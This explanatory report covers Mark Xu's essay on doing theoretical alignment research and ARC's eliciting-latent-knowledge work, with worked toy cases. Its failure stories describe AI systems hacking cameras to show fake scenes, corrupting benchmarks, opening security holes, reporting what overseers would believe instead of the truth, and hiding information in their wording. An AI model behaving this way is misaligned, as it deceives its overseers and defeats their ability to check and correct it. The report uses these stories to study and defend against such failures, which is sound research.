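# Mark Xu's "How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective"

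## What the post is and the research loop it explains

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* is an essay about making progress on a research problem by reasoning, without running experiments. Mark Xu published it on 19 August 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, and on its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. He was then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and he credits most of the content to long conversations with its founder, Paul Christiano. Xu has in mind theoretical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend.

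Xu offers "one way of thinking about how to do one particular type of research", says that other ways and other kinds of research are also productive, and asks readers to imagine an "I think" scattered through the text. He is writing for people who can picture an experimenter's working day but not a theorist's. Some of them want to do theory but don't know how to start, and others doubt that anyone can make progress on it.

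### ARC and the worst-case standard

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posted *ARC is hiring!* in December 2021, it was a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with two researchers, Christiano and Xu. Ten days after Xu's essay came out, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland counted three researchers in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, and listed a separate project, alongside the theory work, on whether language models could successfully seek power. Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and had gone on to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, as Daniel Filan says when introducing a podcast interview with him.

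ARC aimed to find alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked inside. This demanding goal explains the unusual standard by which Christiano and Xu judged ideas.

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, starts from the outcome he most wants to avoid, an "egregiously misaligned" AI, which strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He points out that most techniques for preventing this depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how both change with size, which researchers don't know. He would rather have an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. The algorithm also has to be competitive, so that developers who use it don't fall behind those who don't. Under his worst-case standard, one plausible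 story of failure is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely the story is.

Meeting that standard is harder than building something that works in practice, and may be impossible, but Christiano thinks aiming for it could make the research easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail usually takes less time than finding out how it really behaves. The algorithm has to work in extreme and simple cases as well as realistic ones, so the theorist can spend most of the time on simple ones. And since the theorist has considered a very wide range of failures, the result has a decent chance of working on future AI systems whose design nobody can describe yet.

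Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and so was hardly neutral, based his case for speed on feedback. In *AI alignment research links*, Karnofsky observes that alignment theory has no natural test of whether an insight matters, so it is easy to spend years on "fake progress". If researchers reject an idea whenever they can conceive of a way it fails, they can expect to produce concrete proposals and counterexamples every day. ARC concedes that researchers working this way may throw out strategies that rely on some helpful structure in real models.

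Christiano guesses that there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. He bases his optimism on a "soup of optimistic intuitions", one of which is that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one. He would count the second result as a win too. If every algorithm fails, he hopes to distil the failures into a simple case where misalignment looks inevitable. He also thinks there is a roughly even chance that theory will yield no big insight, which is why he wanted experimental work to go on in parallel.

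### One round, worked through

Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. His simplest example is training on human feedback.

The AI in the example observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. They show the predicted videos to people, ask how good each future looks, and train another model to predict those ratings. When the AI runs, it searches for a plan whose predicted video will get a high rating.

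In the failure story, the predictive model captures the world better than the people who rate its videos do. There may then be plans that gain influence over the world through steps that are obvious in the model's terms but invisible to a person watching the video. An AI with that influence can hack the cameras and make them show a fake scene, which can look much better than any achievable future. The search then picks the plan that leads to the fake scene, because it selects for the best-looking video.

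Christiano doesn't know whether or when a real system would do this. He thinks it's pretty likely eventually, though it might take a long time. Under the worst-case standard, he doesn't need to know. The story is consistent with what he believes about the world, so he drops the proposal and looks for another.

It matters a great deal whether a story is plausible, and Christiano checks this by adding detail and seeing whether the story still holds together. In the human-feedback story, the AI's plan might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human reviewer understands, and send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Or the developers might want a design for a computing cluster, and the AI might corrupt the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. The story remains plausible with these details added. Another of his stories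 at first did not. In it, an AI predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom, which he noticed is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of the scene. He then replaced the atoms with a less extreme model that is still alien to human concepts, and the problem he had been worried about came back.

### The diamond and the camera

The human-feedback algorithm fails because people see only what the cameras show, while the AI's predictive model also covers what happens off screen. An obvious fix is to ask the AI about what people can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this fix into a research problem, called ELK, of getting an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what its human overseers can't see. Xu takes nearly all the examples in his essay from ELK.

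Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owners to follow, and the owners watch through a camera. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would come next. The owners approve of videos that show the diamond still on its pedestal. But a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, produces the same video. So the owners add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

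The natural idea is to train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant. People label these situations with the right answers and hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues break this idea by specifying how the predictor and the humans each reason. Both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by arrows that show which variable depends on which. The two nets have different variables. The predictor's net might have one for each point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters then fit the training data:

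- The direct translator answers from what the AI itself represents as true. It takes the values in the predictor's net and converts them into the human's variables, for example by finding which point in space contains the diamond and checking whether that point is inside the vault.
- The human simulator answers what a human looking at the same observations would believe. It takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

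The direct translator computes D(*z*), where *z* is the state of the predictor's net, and the human simulator computes H(*v*, *a*), where *v* is the video and *a* is the actions. The developers chose only training examples that people would label correctly, so D(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*) on the whole training set, and both reporters receive the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ only later, when a stronger AI finds a way to take the diamond that no viewer could detect. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a lower loss in training than the direct translator.

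Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. None of this shows that it would be a human simulator, but by their standard the uncertainty is enough to reject the strategy.

They present the exchange as one round of a game between a builder and a breaker, and call the method essentially the same as the one in Christiano's earlier post. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, here the pair of mismatched Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter they would want in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder may then argue that the scenario is inconsistent. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

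A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly false, and the model knows it is false. The report sets aside borderline cases and philosophical puzzles about what "knowing" means while clear-cut failures remain, and in 2021 there were plenty. It goes through many more proposals without reaching a solution, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC no longer pursues most of them. At the time, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

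### What Xu wanted to add

Xu thinks that both texts, one of which he co-wrote, only outline the loop. They tell the reader to propose solutions and generate counterexamples, but don't explain what to do in between. This is slightly unfair to Christiano, who does list what he tries at different points. For example, when he can't defeat an algorithm, he specifies it more fully until a failure is easier to find, and when every algorithm looks doomed, he rechecks the failure stories for a contradiction. But his list is about which side of the game to play next. A beginner told to play the builder still has to come up with an algorithm and know what it should do in a case nobody has seen before.

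Xu argues that theorists work much as experimenters do. They look at data, develop a sense of what is going on, turn it into a hypothesis, and try to disprove it. The theorist's data are thought experiments, toy examples and computations. Xu thinks many people instead imagine a theorist sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives. He accepts that good feedback from the real world is harder to get in theory, and that this makes theory harder than experiment. He claims only that a theorist can get enough of it to make steady progress.

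Xu supports this by quoting the mathematician Terence Tao's account of how major problems in pure mathematics get solved, in twenty-three steps that may take several people years or decades. Someone solves a toy version of the problem, extends the method to a few similar cases, and realises that it depends on a property they all share. Someone then finds counterexamples that lack the property. The simplest counterexample resembles a problem in another field, and a method from that field solves it after much adaptation. After many repetitions, mathematicians have two families of methods and conjecture that each case can be solved by one of them. They reduce this to a single key conjecture, someone finds a new method that settles an important special case, and the rest follows quickly.

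Tao's story resembles builder and breaker, but the mathematician in it knows from the start what would count as a solution. Someone working on ELK has no such statement, which matters for what Xu does next. For example, it is hard to say what the right answer is for a reporter to give when the predictor's concepts have no clear match among human ones.

So Xu's version of the loop begins further back. He imagines designing an algorithm to accomplish some task T, such as eliciting latent knowledge, across a range of situations S, such as the different ways an AI might work inside. The theorist's goal is an intuition about how to do T in every S that is precise enough to write down as rules, and at that point the rules are the algorithm. Getting there involves four kinds of work, which Xu calls modes:

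1. Figuring out what you want to happen in real-world cases.
2. Translating that into requirements for simple cases.
3. Articulating an algorithm that solves the simple cases.
4. Finding cases where the algorithm doesn't do what you want.

Two of Xu's four modes correspond to roles in the ELK report, where the builder articulates an algorithm and the breaker finds bad cases. The other two are about deciding what to ask for. They expand a step that takes up one line in the ELK report, where the builder states which reporter they would want.

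In practice, a theorist works in all the modes at once, with shifting emphasis. Xu finds it common to spend a day or two mainly in one mode, but would start to worry after about three, because the feedback comes from moving between modes. These timings are based on the kind of problem he works on. One reader asked in the comments whether a scale of days or weeks would also suit research in computational complexity or other work on alignment.

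## Deciding what a solution should do, in real cases and in toy cases

Theorists need to know what an algorithm should do before they can tell whether it fails. In Xu's first mode, they settle this for real cases by solving the task by hand. They take one situation at a time and ask what accomplishing the task would look like in that situation.

For ELK, Xu and his colleagues began with two predictors, one that simulates low-level physics and one that derives logical sentences by rules of inference. He also suggests stranger predictors, such as the chess engine Stockfish. In each case, the theorist asks how the reporter should answer. Xu wants an extremely precise answer in a handful of cases, which can serve as the final test of any algorithm. He thinks it's fine to be very unsure about most of the others.

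### Questions about real cases

One question listed in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* is whether a supposedly bad outcome leads to actual harm in any story the theorist can tell. Hacking a camera in a vault leads to the loss of a diamond at most. Christiano and colleagues tell a deliberately silly story with higher stakes, about an AI called Cakey that learns from people's scores for its cakes. Once it is smart enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes ten out of ten forever. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Xu described an AI that kills everyone after hacking the heartbeat sensors and cameras so that they keep showing happy, healthy people. He was explaining that overseers can't rely on checking whether the AI has killed anyone, because they couldn't find out from any sensor reading.

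Xu also asks the reverse question, under what assumptions an outcome would be good. Christiano and colleagues sketch how people could steer a powerful AI if a reporter answered every plain question honestly. A person would use the answers to choose which future version of themselves to trust with later decisions, that version would choose another, and so on. Christiano and colleagues list what this requires, including that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gains influence on their behalf, and that people are content for it to wait while they work out what they want.

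The theorist can also ask what they would want if something weird were going on. In one of the ELK report's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second advert for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing ever looks wrong to them. It seems impossible to say what an AI should have warned them about. The theorist can still say what is wrong with the outcome without being able to detect the manipulation. The viewer could have watched many other adverts, had no strong preference among them beforehand, and after nearly all of them would have thought the paperclip future a bad one. Christiano and colleagues expect a formal version of this argument to be very complicated.

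Xu's remaining advice for hard cases is to find a situation with only part of the difficulty and handle it separately. The ELK report asks only for answers to questions that people already understand, on the theory that an AI that keeps them plainly safe can leave harder questions to their future selves. It also starts with predictors that use a fixed model of the world and puts off those that train new models while they run. A reporter for the second kind would have to solve a smaller ELK problem within the main one, and it's hard to say how before anyone has solved the ordinary problem.

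Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the problem has a drawback. They don't know whether the part they chose contains 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They are also sceptical of research that assumes one part is solved in order to work on the other, because neither part may include the real obstacle.

### The Game of Life case

Xu's list begins with the question "Can I be more specific?", which for a real case means trying to write the situation and its solution as pseudocode. He thinks vague thinking often hides structure that the algorithm will need. The vault example is vague in this way, so Christiano and colleagues rebuild the problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay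 dead.

The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1000-by-1000 block, and they explain the counts by imagining objects. For example, an object of type D has size five and moves diagonally. Instead of objects, the predictor uses a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, and it discards any history that conflicts with the counts so far.

Now suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain place contains a D at a certain time. The two reporters work like this:

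- The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have this pattern at that place and time.
- The human simulator reduces each history to the counts that people would see, works out what they would infer from those counts, and averages the results.

Each takes about ten lines of pseudocode. Xu calls the example a small breakthrough because it gave ARC an extremely precise sense of what it wanted in at least one case.

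Christiano and colleagues also use the example to compare the sizes of the two reporters. The direct translator has to store every cell of every pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the total number of cells. The human simulator only has to store how objects behave, and they assume the length of that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator may be the longer program and, by a similar argument, the slower one. Training that favours short or fast programs could then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

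This precision depends on choosing a convenient world, in which every human object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. Christiano and colleagues say they can't specify in general what the translation should be, or even why one should exist. Their method only needs some cases where the right translation is clear.

### Potshot algorithms

Most real cases are much messier than the Game of Life. It is hard to write an algorithm for them without practising on something simpler, and hard to tell what the algorithm would do. A theorist can still reject an algorithm by telling a plausible story of how it fails, but this relies heavily on their judgement of what is plausible.

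Xu nevertheless recommends making some quick attempts at the full problem, which he calls potshot algorithms. One may work if the problem is easy, just as people often solve simple maths problems by shuffling symbols without really understanding the proof. Otherwise, the failures show where the obstacles are, so he often finds it worth writing out a potshot and its counterexample in full, even when he doesn't expect the extra detail to change the conclusion.

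Xu counts most of the proposals in the ELK report as potshots. The first few try to improve the training data. A person who operates the vault knows what trick they are playing, so they can correctly label cases that would fool an observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while the observer thinks of three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gets a bad score. But one that checks all hundred flaws gets a perfect score and still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

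The next proposal is for AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. This fails if training the predictor uncovers such physics more efficiently than anything resembling science could, because teaching people might then take far more resources than building the predictor. Another proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

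Christiano and colleagues then stopped trying to fix the data alone and looked for ways to penalise the human simulator for how it computes its answers. One idea is to penalise complexity, which runs into the size problem that the Game of Life makes precise. Another is to penalise reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that needs the whole video should be penalised more than one that only needs the diamond's location. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can tell what people will believe.

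The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for new proposals, gives another example. The human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or fake, so perhaps training should reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the worlds that fit the video.

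Xu says that he and his colleagues thought these proposals had a non-trivial chance of working, and that their failure taught the group a lot about where the difficulties were likely to be. This is his assessment of his own group's work, but the ELK report does record a change of mind. Xu and his co-authors had thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator. They came to think that several of their penalties did this in the simplest version of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or a series of technical ones.

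### Two cameras and a diamond

Once potshots look unlikely to work, Xu moves to his second mode, in which he builds toy cases and works out what he wants in each. He tries to specify every detail, for example by writing the case as a circuit of true-or-false variables. The example he was working on when he wrote the essay has two cameras, x and y. The variable d is true if the diamond is there, and hx and hy are true if someone has hacked camera x or camera y:

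x := d OR hx

y := d OR hy

Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera. Xu considers three rules a reporter might use to say whether the diamond is there. Reporting d itself is clearly good, and reporting "x AND y" is clearly bad, since it only repeats what the screens show. He isn't sure about a more cautious rule, "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy", which gives a yes only if the diamond is there and neither camera has been hacked.

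The table lists all eight states, with 1 for true, 0 for false, and bold for answers that differ from d. The probabilities are illustrative and don't come from Xu. They follow from assuming that the diamond is there half the time, each hack happens one time in ten, and the three events are independent.

| d | hx | hy | x | y | Reporter: d | Reporter: x AND y | Reporter: d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy | Probability |
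|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0.5% |

The reporter "x AND y" is wrong in one state, where it reports a diamond even though the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras. This happens 0.5% of the time. The cautious reporter misses a real diamond in three states, which together occur 9.5% of the time, so it is wrong nineteen times as often.

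But these rates assume that hacks happen by chance. In the vault, an AI searches for actions that will get approval, and if hacking two cameras is easier than stopping a thief, it will steer towards the one state that "x AND y" gets wrong. The cautious reporter never reports that a missing diamond is present, however hard the AI searches.

Xu leaves open whether the cautious reporter is acceptable. It works well as an alarm, but it doesn't tell the owners where the diamond is. When the diamond is there and a camera is hacked, it gives a plainly false answer, which is how the ELK report defines a failure. Yet Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would also choose caution, training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

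Xu then varies the example. Something might block a camera's view, which he represents with ox and oy:

x := (d AND NOT ox) OR hx

y := (d AND NOT oy) OR hy

Suppose the diamond is there, but something blocks both cameras and someone has hacked them to show a diamond. The screens are right by accident, since neither picture comes from the real diamond. The theorist has to decide whether the reporter should report that the diamond is there or that the cameras are filming it. This question was easy to miss in the simpler circuit.

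### What the toy case leaves out

In another variation the two hacks are strongly correlated. If they always happen together, still one time in ten, "x AND y" wrongly reports a diamond 5% of the time instead of 0.5%. At this limit there is really only one hack, h. Xu's text has "hx := h and hy = y", where the last letter is evidently a slip for h, and the circuit becomes:

x := d OR h

y := d OR h

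Swapping d and h leaves both lines unchanged, so a diamond with no hack produces the same pictures as a hack with no diamond, and nothing in the circuit shows which variable is the diamond. In the original version, d was the only variable that affected both cameras, so a rule such as "report the common cause" would have picked it out, but now h is a common cause too. Adding the probabilities back would distinguish the two variables only for someone who already knew that diamonds are more common than hacks.

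When a toy case looks impossible, Xu goes back to the real case and asks whether he still thinks it can be solved. If he does, the toy case must lack some structure that makes the real one solvable. He compares this to NP-hard problems. No known method is fast on every instance of them, but people often solve particular instances extremely quickly, so those instances must have some helpful structure.

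Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up that describes joint work with Xu, suggests what the missing structure might be. Real cameras each produce millions of pixels, and their images of the diamond are consistent across angles and over time. Normally this is because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber built the fake to match. A detailed predictor would represent these as different processes, while in the toy circuit each is a single true-or-false variable feeding the same OR. The follow-up proposes asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

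This may not be enough. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a real case as difficult as the toy one, and his closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than 3, 11 and 17. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons, and the test doesn't distinguish them.

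Mathematicians have since found better tests that can, so this isn't a true counterexample, and Christiano didn't know of one. But people used the Fermat test for years before those tests were found, and a predictor might similarly lack a test that distinguishes diamonds from hacks. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

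### Checking that the answers agree

Xu has another way to test his sense of what he wants, which is to look for rules about how the answers in different cases should combine. Let f(s) be what he wants the reporter to say about a statement s. He might conjecture that f(a AND b) = f(a) AND f(b), and similarly that f(NOT a) = NOT f(a). De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, says that "a OR b" is the same as "NOT (NOT a AND NOT b)". The two conjectures therefore fix what he must want for OR:

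f(a OR b) = NOT f(NOT a AND NOT b)

= NOT (f(NOT a) AND f(NOT b))

= NOT (NOT f(a) AND NOT f(b))

= f(a) OR f(b)

If Xu finds an example of OR where he wants something else, at least one of the conjectures is wrong. He also uses conflicts like this to look for proofs that no solution can exist.

The same kind of check exposes a problem with the cautious reporter. Suppose it confirms a statement only when the statement is true and both cameras are sound. This fits the rules for AND and OR but breaks the rule for NOT. If someone has hacked a camera, the reporter confirms neither "the diamond is there" nor "the diamond is gone". To keep the rule for NOT, it would have to confirm that the diamond is gone whenever it doesn't confirm that the diamond is there, and it would be wrong if a camera had been hacked but the diamond was still there. So a reporter this cautious should have a third answer,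 such as "I can't vouch for it".

These checks all require a precisely described vault. Xu thinks being specific is generally the most important thing in research, especially in theory. He warns that people often try to be concrete by using real-world examples whose descriptions leave out complicated structure. For example, a theorist can't calculate anything from "Suppose you have pictures of animals, some of which are dogs," even though it sounds concrete.

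Xu prefers to start with sequences of 1,000 bits. Each sequence is made by drawing 1,000 numbers from a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and keeping only their signs. The distribution has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which sets how strongly the numbers vary together. A sequence counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. A theorist can work with this definition straight away. For example, if the numbers are independent, each bit is 1 half the time, and only about one sequence in a quadrillion is a dog. To have any dogs to study, the theorist must choose a Σ that makes the first 50 bits tend to agree.

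## Writing a general algorithm and finding where it fails

After the first two modes, a theorist has a handful of cases and knows the right answer in each. In the third mode, they look for one algorithm that gives all of these answers without treating any case specially. Xu looks for it by going back over the reasoning behind the answers and asking what general rule it followed. When writing the rule down, the theorist often finds that they were less sure of what they wanted than they thought.

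### From answers to a rule

For this mode, *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* mostly suggests comparing cases. It recommends asking how you knew what you wanted in one case, and whether the same reasoning holds in a very similar one. If two cases have different answers, it suggests looking for a sequence of changes that turns one into the other. It also suggests asking whether a single toy case could represent two real situations that call for different answers. The symmetric circuit, in which both cameras show "d OR h", is such a case because either letter could be the diamond.

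A proposal from the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest shows how a sequence of cases can lead to an algorithm. A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, and nobody watching could notice. What happens in the room hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives similar answers. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from a missing diamond on the first nine attempts to a safe one on the tenth. Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters for such jumps, for example when their answers change a lot but the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

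Xu would then ask whether all the cases share some property P that the algorithm relies on. This proposal relies on the predictor representing similar worlds by similar internal states. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence hardly changes the predictor's state, but the new sentence may describe a completely different world.

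Xu also warns that a simple baseline may account for all of an algorithm's success. In machine learning, a complicated algorithm sometimes does well only because it imitates linear regression, which would have done well by itself. Similarly, a theorist's algorithm may succeed only because it is biased toward simple answers and every case so far has had a simple one.

Theorists often solve one case with a trick that has no visible connection to how they solved another. Xu suggests either defining the difference precisely and splitting the problem in two, or looking for a hidden way the two solutions are the same. If neither works, he goes back to the examples until his intuition is sharper.

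### Does a reliable intuition contain an algorithm?

Xu expects this effort to succeed because he thinks that if you can intuitively solve every case, your intuition must be running some algorithm that solves every case, and the remaining task is to extract it.

The claim is hard to deny for anyone who thinks of the brain as a kind of computer, but it implies less than it seems to. The theorist has checked only a handful of cases, and many different rules would give the same answers on those cases. People can also do many things reliably, such as recognising a face, without being able to say how. And the theorist may be using information that the algorithm won't have. In the two-camera case, the theorist can easily see that the reporter should report d, because the theorist chose d to stand for the diamond. A real predictor has no such labels, and most of the problem is working out which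 part of it represents the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues don't accept intuition as a solution either. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the program. People might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday objects, and the right match might "click into place". But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any predictor they might receive. Xu's claim is a reason to keep looking for a rule, but it doesn't show that the theorist is close to finding one.

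### One round with two cameras

Xu gives no ELK examples for the third and fourth modes, because they would need too much context. The following round, invented for this report, uses his two-camera circuit, in which x is "d OR hx" and y is "d OR hy".

The builder proposes collecting correct labels from situations where nobody has hacked a camera and using the simplest function that matches them as the reporter. The builder measures simplicity by counting ANDs, ORs and NOTs, so a single variable scores zero.

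When nobody has hacked a camera, x and y both equal d, so the functions d, x and y all match every label. They are also equally simple, so the rule can't distinguish them. If training happens to produce x, the reporter fails when d = 0 and hx = 1, because the diamond is gone but the hacked camera shows one.

The builder responds by adding labels from situations where someone has hacked exactly one camera. The hacker can supply these labels. Now x gives a wrong answer when the diamond is gone and camera x is hacked, and y fails likewise. "x AND y" still matches every label, but it uses one operation and d uses none, so the rule picks d.

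This looks like success, but the preference for simplicity did all the work, and it worked only because the predictor stores the diamond's presence in a single variable. That is the hidden property P. Suppose instead that the predictor keeps track of 1,000 points in the vault, and the diamond is there if it is at any of them:

d := p1 OR p2 OR ... OR p1000

If only the p's are stored, a truthful reporter now needs 999 ORs, while "x AND y" still needs one AND. The rule picks "x AND y", which reports a diamond when the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras. The builder could also ask for labels on double hacks, but people can't label hacks that nobody understands.

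### From one failure to a class of failures

Between finding a failure and trying again, the theorist in Xu's loop becomes tentatively convinced that a whole class of algorithms can't work. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe an AI's environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and call an answer honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable.

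One example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn to predict what the engineer would say, and would then misjudge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any of the AIs that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. A second theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training follow a pattern that an AI can learn. In that case, every AI that performs optimally is dishonest, because copying the mistakes gets a higher score.

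The main theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. If two AIs score equally and the method has no preference between them, either could result. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is, but it does show that a solution would need some reason to favour the honest AI other than its behaviour in training. The two-camera rule had such a reason, simplicity, so the theorem doesn't cover its failure with the 1,000 points.

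In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), tsvibt recommends generalising from failures much more boldly, by turning a failed proposal into a claim of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X" and then trying to refute it. Such claims will often be wrong, but tsvibt thinks having hypotheses is better than having none.

### Making failures precise

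Xu finds the fourth mode, looking for failures, generally much easier than the others, because by then the theorist has a precise algorithm and a precise sense of what it should do. He is suspicious of calling an algorithm "intuitively broken", since most of the learning comes from stating exactly why it breaks. In the two-camera round, comparing 999 operations with one shows the builder which assumption failed more clearly than the fair complaint that "simplicity is a poor guide to truth" would have.

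His own example is about sorting. Someone who wants an algorithm that sorts n items in fewer than 2n log2(n) comparisons can, he writes, probably find out whether they have one by trying the list [4, 2, 1, 3]. This list is too short to catch an ordinary slow method. For four items the limit is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 comparisons, and comparing every pair once takes only 6. The number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n, so this method must eventually exceed the limit. It first does so at 18 items:

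| Items | Comparing every pair | Limit, 2n log2(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 17 | 136 | about 139 |
| 18 | 153 | about 150 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1,329 |

Xu's list would expose only a very wasteful method, such as one that makes 16 comparisons, rather than fewer, by comparing each of the four items with all four, including itself.

The mistake still supports his advice, because the limit is precise enough for anyone to check his example with arithmetic, which they couldn't do with "fast enough". Xu adds that it's harder to test whether an algorithm is O(n log n), meaning its running time stays below some constant times n log n once n is large. No single list can refute this, since a large enough constant puts the bound above the running time for any one list. To refute it, the theorist has to show that every constant eventually fails.

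Christiano and colleagues are less strict in their daily work. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of proposals, and the builder adds detail only if the breaker has trouble. They leave steps vague when they expect they could make them precise, as mathematicians do with informal proofs. If they can't make a vague counterexample precise, they take it as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far.

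### What counts as a fair counterexample

A breaker could always object that the algorithm will meet a situation its designers didn't foresee. This objection applies to every algorithm, so the builder learns nothing from it. Under the ELK rules, the breaker must therefore describe a case where the model gives a plainly false answer even though it understands the question and knows the answer is false. Christiano and colleagues say a model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. It most likely knows the answer is false if it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

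The judges of the ELK contest also had to decide how much a counterexample could assume. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 that survived all the counterexamples it had listed so far. Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with another task. A bad reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so it gave only honourable mentions to the proposals that the trick defeated. Better versions restricted the wording and checked that answers were consistent. A reporter could still hide information in answers that nothing else constrained, such as answers about the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave those proposals prizes even though it still counted them as broken.

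Whether pessimism is fair also depends on the reason for it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons that he thinks people confuse. If an AI is searching for a plan that its reviewers will miss, even a very rare bad plan matters. Training doesn't search for dangerous models in this way, so if a few could pass through it, the risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might find. A third reason is that a method that works under a worst-case assumption also works in easier conditions. Cryptographers assume for this reason that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false.

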